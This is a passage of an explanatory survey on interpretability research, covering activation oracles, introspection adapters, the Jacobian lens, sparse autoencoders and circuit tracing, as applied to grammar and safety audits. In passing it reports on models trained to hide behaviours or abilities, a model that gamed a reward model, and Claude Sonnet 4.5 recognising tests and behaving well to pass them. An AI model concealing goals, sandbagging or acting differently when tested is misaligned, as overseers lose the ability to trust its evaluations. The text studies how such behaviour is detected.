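Early versions needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, give a model a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is", replace the activation at X with a captured vector, and have the model continue the sentence. The results depend heavily on how the vector is scaled, so Li and colleagues gave the untrained model five attempts. Later in 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains the decoder on questions and answers, mainly about the instructions a model had received.

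Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to more kinds of question. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. In one of their tests, it has to say whether a sentence is about one person or several. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the steps are as follows:

1. The target processes "Sarah and Mike are dancing." The researchers save the residual stream vector v at the last token, after layer 18 of 36.
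2. They write a prompt for the oracle: "Layer 18: ? Is this sentence referring to one individual?" The first question mark is a placeholder for the vector. The prompt doesn't contain the sentence about Sarah and Mike.
3. The oracle processes the prompt through its first two layers, which gives the placeholder a vector h. The researchers add v to it, rescaled to the same length as h:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

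4. The remaining layers run as usual. Attention heads can now move information from the placeholder to the later words of the question.
5. At the end of the prompt, the oracle assigns probabilities to the next token. The correct answer is "No".

For step 3, suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), with length 20. Rescaling v to the length of h gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). Without rescaling, vectors from different layers could be far too large or too small for the oracle to use.

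The oracle learned from about a million examples. About 64,000 were LatentQA questions, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about topics such as sentiment and verb tense, built from existing labelled datasets. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the captured activations. These examples need no labels because the text contains the answers, so they partly avoid the shortage of checked answers.

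### Is the decoder reading the activation or guessing?

The vector in step 1 may contain enough information to reconstruct "Sarah and Mike are dancing." The oracle could then answer as any reader of the sentence would. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer would be correct but would reveal nothing beyond the text.

One control is to ask the oracles for information that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on made-up biographies of 100 people, then captured activations while the models read only "My name is" and a person's name. They had shuffled the facts among the people, so that Ahmed Hassan's favourite food, for example, couldn't be guessed from his name. When asked for such facts, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained versions. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the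 time. The models trained on the biographies answered over 80% of similar questions correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but missed most of what the models could answer.

In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals.

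In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made text inversion harder during training as well. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31 (0 is chance performance), the largest improvement from any single change. With all their changes, the score reached 0.44.

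The improved oracles still often invent details. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles answer even when confidence is low. To reduce such errors, Bauer and colleagues ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items with an answer. Repeating the question would not help where an oracle makes the same mistake every time.

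Performance on new kinds of questions is harder to predict. Oracles trained on a wider mixture of tasks usually did better on tasks they had not seen, including tests on models with hidden behaviours. But when Bauer and colleagues gave an oracle extra training on particular tasks, it never beat a simple linear probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether an oracle can express it, so the target model may have represented something that the oracle fails to mention.

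A poor score can also come from how researchers grade the answers. In one test, an oracle nearly always answered "No" and was right only half the time, no better than chance. But its probability of answering "Yes" tended to be higher when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. Ferrara's untrained Qwen model showed the same kind of signal in its confidence but not in its answers.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

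Activation oracles answer questions about particular vectors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to describe lasting habits, without giving them any captured activations.

The researchers started with Llama-3.3-70B and made hundreds of versions, each with a habit such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes each version describe its own habit when asked. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had implanted the habits.

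If the adapter has learned a general way to report habits, it should also work on models made by other methods. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used model internals. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses per model.

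The adapter also missed things and raised false alarms. One test model had learned dozens of habits that all helped it get high scores from a reward model, a system that rates answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits but never the goal behind them. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of the adapter's replies described this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its replies on similar models that lacked the behaviour.

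These reports may be useful to someone checking a model before release, but they don't identify the mechanisms behind the habits.

### What a model is ready to say

A trained decoder may describe information that the target model would never output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked instead for information that a model is already disposed to output. They used the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts.

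A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number responds to a small change in each input number. Hernandez and colleagues averaged such responses to get the matrix W in their formula for relations. Averaging helps distinguish directions that affect a word consistently from those whose effect varies with context. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the log probability of "bread" by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in three contexts. The average is 0.4, and the direction consistently makes the model more likely to say "bread". If another direction changes it by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, the average is 0, because the direction has large effects in some contexts but no stable connection with the word.

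Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens finds. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose, in which a small part of the brain's information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an image that comes to mind as an example of the available information, and the control of posture or breathing as an example of automatic processing.

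The lens goes further than a probe because it estimates how an activation affects the output, not just what someone can decode from it. But the estimate is approximate because it averages responses to small changes, and it can miss effects that depend on context. A representation outside the J-space may therefore still strongly influence the output, and a probe may still find it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. They exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey, an author of the paper they were discussing, while writing their commentary, and that paper changed partly in response, so the commentary is not an independent replication. Bauer and colleagues also got their best single-layer results from an intermediate layer, 62% of the way through the network. This fits the idea that information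 is easiest to put into words in intermediate layers, but the methods are too different for it to count as confirmation.

If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a model could accurately report everything in its J-space and still leave out most of its computation. The features that estimated the size of 36 + 59 may be an example, since they helped produce the answer but didn't correspond to anything the model was about to say. Grammatical agreement is a less clear example, because a direction for plural subjects makes "are" and "were" more likely in many contexts, so the lens might well detect it. But that would show only that the model was ready to write a plural verb, not that it could report that the subject is plural.

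### A test for grammatical relations

Of these studies, Karvonen and colleagues' came closest to testing grammar. It used questions like the one about Sarah and Mike to check whether oracles could tell singular subjects from plural ones without having been trained to do so. But number is a property of the subject, not a relation between words, and an oracle could answer by reconstructing the sentence and counting the names. None of these studies required a decoder to say which noun is the subject of which verb.

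A direct test could capture the vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" and ask an oracle which noun the next verb will agree with. The answer "keys" would prove little, because the oracle could have recovered the words from the vector and applied the grammar rule itself. The informative cases are those where the model's computation leads to a different answer than the text does.

The model's own mistakes are one source of such cases. Suppose it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". An oracle that relied on the text would answer "keys", but one that described the computation might answer "cabinet". Researchers would have to confirm by intervention that "cabinet" had caused the mistake.

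Ambiguous sentences would allow a more controlled version. Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's activations towards each of the two parses of "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". Researchers could make the same edits in a newer model and ask an oracle whether the dog is part of what the woman saw. The words stay the same under both edits, so an oracle that relied on them would give the same answer twice. If the oracle's answer changed along with the model's choice between "were" and "was", the answer would depend on the structure the model was using. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

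Researchers could check whether the ability carries over by training the oracle on simple sentences and testing it on sentences with relative clauses or invented words. They should also run a polar probe on the same vectors. If the probe did equally well, the oracle would be easier to use but would not have revealed any more grammar than the probe.

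## How much of a current model can researchers explain?

Researchers have looked for syntax in many models with many methods. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles dated through July 2025, which report 3,074 separate results.

### What the studies of syntax add up to

Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the activations. Of the 140 that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These percentages don't show how much of a model's grammar researchers can explain, because each study counts equally, whether it finds one attention head for direct objects or traces agreement from the noun to the verb.

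Researchers also tend to publish positive findings more often than negative ones, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how strong this bias is here, but we can roughly estimate its possible effect. About 125 of the 147 studies (85%) were successful, and the other 22 had mixed or negative results. If unsuccessful studies are published half as often as successful ones, those 22 represent 44 studies that were carried out, and the true success rate is 125 out of 169, or 74%. If they are published a quarter as often, the rate is 59%. In either case, most studies would still have found syntactic information, but the evidence would be much less uniform.

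Scores on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, may suffer less from this bias, since a paper can report a low score as easily as a high one. The average across 25 papers is 72%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it mixes strong models with very weak ones. The median score is above 85% on every kind of agreement, but below 75% on quantifiers, on words like "ever" that need a suitable context, and on what "himself" can refer to. Only 11 of the 25 papers give results by category, so selective reporting could still affect these comparisons.

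Models also do worse in languages with fewer digital resources. Graichen and colleagues analysed another 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages and found that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support.

Probing studies succeed about as often on the phenomena that models handle badly as on agreement, so they don't show the same contrast between easy and hard phenomena. This fits the 32-model study, in which probe accuracy did not predict grammatical behaviour.

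The evidence is also narrow. English is the only language covered in 69% of the articles, BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results, and only 19% of the studies intervene on a model. Most of the studies (59%) look only at models that, like BERT, use the words on both sides of a given word, while 28% look only at models that, like chatbots, use only the preceding words. Graichen and colleagues tried to combine the studies of mechanisms by method and phenomenon, but the resulting groups were too small and too varied to compare. So even for syntax, researchers have many separate findings but no overall account of how a model uses grammar.

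### What a good explanation has to do

Barez and colleagues propose five standards for judging claims about a model's internals. We can apply them to the simple agreement circuit described earlier, in which an attention head copies the plural mark from "keys" to "cabinet" and later components make "are" more likely:

- Attribution faithfulness: if a method rates the attention head as important, changing the head should have a correspondingly large effect.
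- Completeness: the circuit should account for most of the model's agreement behaviour, including unusual sentences.
- Stability: the same circuit should turn up after a change of random seed or a rewording of the test sentences.
- Causal validity: agreement should fail without the circuit and survive with the circuit alone, and unrelated abilities should not depend on it.
- Human interpretability: people who know the explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

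Two of the measures for causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with the circuit alone / normal performance

Suppose we measure performance by how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is", and the normal value is 4. If the preference falls to 3 without the circuit, necessity is only 0.25. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 3.6, sufficiency is 0.9. The same circuit can have both scores when other components can perform its function in its absence. Researchers who measured only necessity would think the circuit unimportant, and those who measured only sufficiency might miss the other components.

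Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, but they cite no study for this figure. Even if the figure is right, it applies to single behaviours that researchers chose to study, not to everything a model does.

Researchers have also repeatedly had to revise their explanations of very small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account. Each explanation had experimental support, so an explanation that passes a set of tests may still need revision.

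### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, seemed to offer a way to describe a whole model instead of one behaviour at a time. This would work best if every autoencoder trained on a model learned the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether they do by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

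The features that change may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare details of the text's surface form.

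Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs can recover the same small region of activation space but divide it differently. For example, one autoencoder might learn the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two pairs have no features in common, but they cover the same plane.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural features in Pythia-70M with TopK autoencoders. Removing those features changed the verb, so the model uses the information they contain. But another training run might divide this information into different features, with different labels.

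The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as a feature. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful, or into several that respond only to the word itself.

Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with "s" fails to respond to "short" because a feature specific to "short" has taken over that information. Similarly, a feature for plural subjects could miss "keys" if the dictionary had a separate feature for that word, so the missing response would not mean that the model had failed to mark "keys" as plural. Comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same property can reveal such cases.

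Some features are never or almost never active. These dead features can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned autoencoder.

Even a well-tuned autoencoder leaves some error, and it is hard to say how much error is acceptable. One common measure replaces the model's activations with their reconstructions and compares the language model's prediction loss with two others:

share recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

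L_original is the normal loss, and L_ablated is the loss when the activations are replaced with something uninformative. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstructions raise it to 2.4. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, the autoencoder has recovered 95%. If using an average activation raises it only to 4, the same autoencoder has recovered 80%. A high percentage therefore depends partly on how much the chosen replacement raises the loss, and it can't show that the autoencoder and the model reach the same result in the same way.

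Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make autoencoders more useful either. János Kramár and others at Google DeepMind reported negative results from using them on practical tasks, and gave the research a lower priority. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built on sparse features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers weren't looking for. Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe or another method trained with labels may be more reliable for a property researchers can already name, such as grammatical number.

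### How much circuit tracing covers

An autoencoder describes activations but not how the model gets from one to the next. Circuit tracing, which researchers used to study how Claude adds 36 and 59, connects features across layers.

A cross-layer transcoder is a network trained to imitate a model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half the prompts.

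To trace one prompt, researchers make the replacement model reproduce the original model's activations exactly. They copy the original's attention weights and some rescaling factors, then add a correction at each layer. If an MLP's output is (3, 4) and the features produce (3, 3), the correction is (0, 1). The activations match only because these corrections contain everything the features missed.

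The 50% figure doesn't mean that researchers can explain half of the model. The replacement could choose the same word through a different computation, or reproduce most of the model's computation and still rank another word slightly higher. The figure also comes from a fairly small model and short passages like those used to train the transcoder. According to Barez and colleagues, the match is better for factual recall and syntax than for complex reasoning or arithmetic.

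Copying the attention weights means that a trace doesn't explain how the model finds a verb's subject. A trace of "The keys to the cabinet are" might show that a plural feature at "keys" made "are" more likely through an attention head at "cabinet", but it would not explain why that head attended to "keys", the subject.

Training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised AI processors, and Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest models. Percentages from current circuit tracing do not measure how much of a frontier model researchers understand.

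### Is a complete explanation a sensible goal?

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations. The last column shows how well they think each one scales.

| Orientation | Aim | How to judge success | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems without fully explaining the model | Results on practical test tasks | High |
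| Ambitious | Explain the model's computation completely | Faithful explanations that predict what the model will do | Low |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form in training | Whether measurable changes in training match the formation of mechanisms | Low |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and mechanisms | High |
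| Automated | Use software to find and describe features and circuits | Coverage and faithfulness | Medium |

Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, defends the ambitious approach, arguing that partial understanding can't rule out dangerous behaviour in the parts nobody has explained. For example, if researchers examined 30% of a model's computation and found no mechanism for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short and proposes starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

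Researchers can make the task easier by building simpler models. Gao and colleagues trained models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each component has few connections and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. But these models perform worse for their size and take much more compute to train. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

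*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the past year. The team now chooses practical tasks that give clear feedback, and asks whether success on a task would be good evidence of progress towards the research's real goal. Better reconstruction scores for autoencoders had not met this standard, because nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered.

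Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says Nanda believes the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team takes a milder position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but don't rule out that more time and investment could change this, and don't want such research to stop.

Critics worry that practical tests will push out research whose value is hard to see in advance. A commenter on the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that work on model internals has to compete with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources. Projects may then survive because they beat these methods, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. Barez and colleagues report, for example, that changing a model's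 instructions often controls its behaviour better than editing its activations.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direction that made a model always write plural verbs would pass a practical test of control, but it wouldn't explain how the model finds the subject. A safety team deciding whether to release a model next month may find a partial method that works more useful than a complete explanation that arrives too late. The same method would help someone who wants to know how the model uses grammar only if it brought them closer to an explanation.

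### What laboratories have done with these methods

The best-known practical use came before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As Nanda's team describes it, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it. The measured rate then rose to about 8%.

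This result shows that the original 0% was misleading, but 8% may not be the right figure either. The subtraction removed only part of the problem, so the true rate could be higher, but changing the activations might also have caused some of the misbehaviour. The experiment also did not explain how the model recognises a test.

In another 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams to find it. Because the experimenters knew the answer, they could compare the teams' methods directly. Such tests are fairer than a laboratory's account of its own successes, although an implanted goal may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training.

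Methods that read activations don't always help with this kind of investigation. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents investigating other models have gained no clear advantage from tools such as activation oracles over agents that only ask questions and observe the answers. However, the introspection adapters described earlier did better than other tools on models with implanted behaviours.

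It is hard to tell how often outsiders have checked the laboratories' results. They can't repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment without access to the model's activations. Critics of Lindsey's work on concept injection had to use open models for the same reason. Nanda's team discusses Anthropic's figures but has not reproduced them, and Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on Anthropic's global workspace paper was not an independent check.

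Outsiders can test a published method on other models, but this doesn't confirm what a company found in its own. Google DeepMind makes such testing easier by publishing autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Barez and colleagues also criticise the wider field for selecting favourable examples, leaving out simple baselines and saying too little about whether results are reproducible.

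### Why results from small models may not carry over

Open models differ considerably from one another. Switching off the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected because they responded to grammatical errors badly impaired a Gemma model but hardly affected DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Concept injection worked best at much earlier layers in open models than in Claude Opus 4.1. The largest closed models probably differ from the small ones in such details too.

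Models also differ in their training. Small research models often learn only to predict text, whereas companies train their chatbots further to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. One such stage made OLMo-3 less likely to acknowledge hints that had influenced its answers. A finding about how a model explains itself may therefore no longer hold after more training.

Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. Some models have eight experts per layer and others have more than 256, so researchers have many more possible circuits to search.

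This design makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose researchers change the grammatical number stored at "cabinet" and the model switches from "are" to "is". The new number might have caused the switch directly. Or it might have led later routers to choose different experts, which affected the verb for another reason. To separate these effects, researchers could repeat the experiment while forcing the model to use its original experts.

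Some findings hold across models of very different sizes, such as the dependency trees that structural probes recover and the mechanisms that track which items belong together. Findings about what information a model encodes therefore seem more likely to carry over to other models than findings about which layers or attention heads use it.
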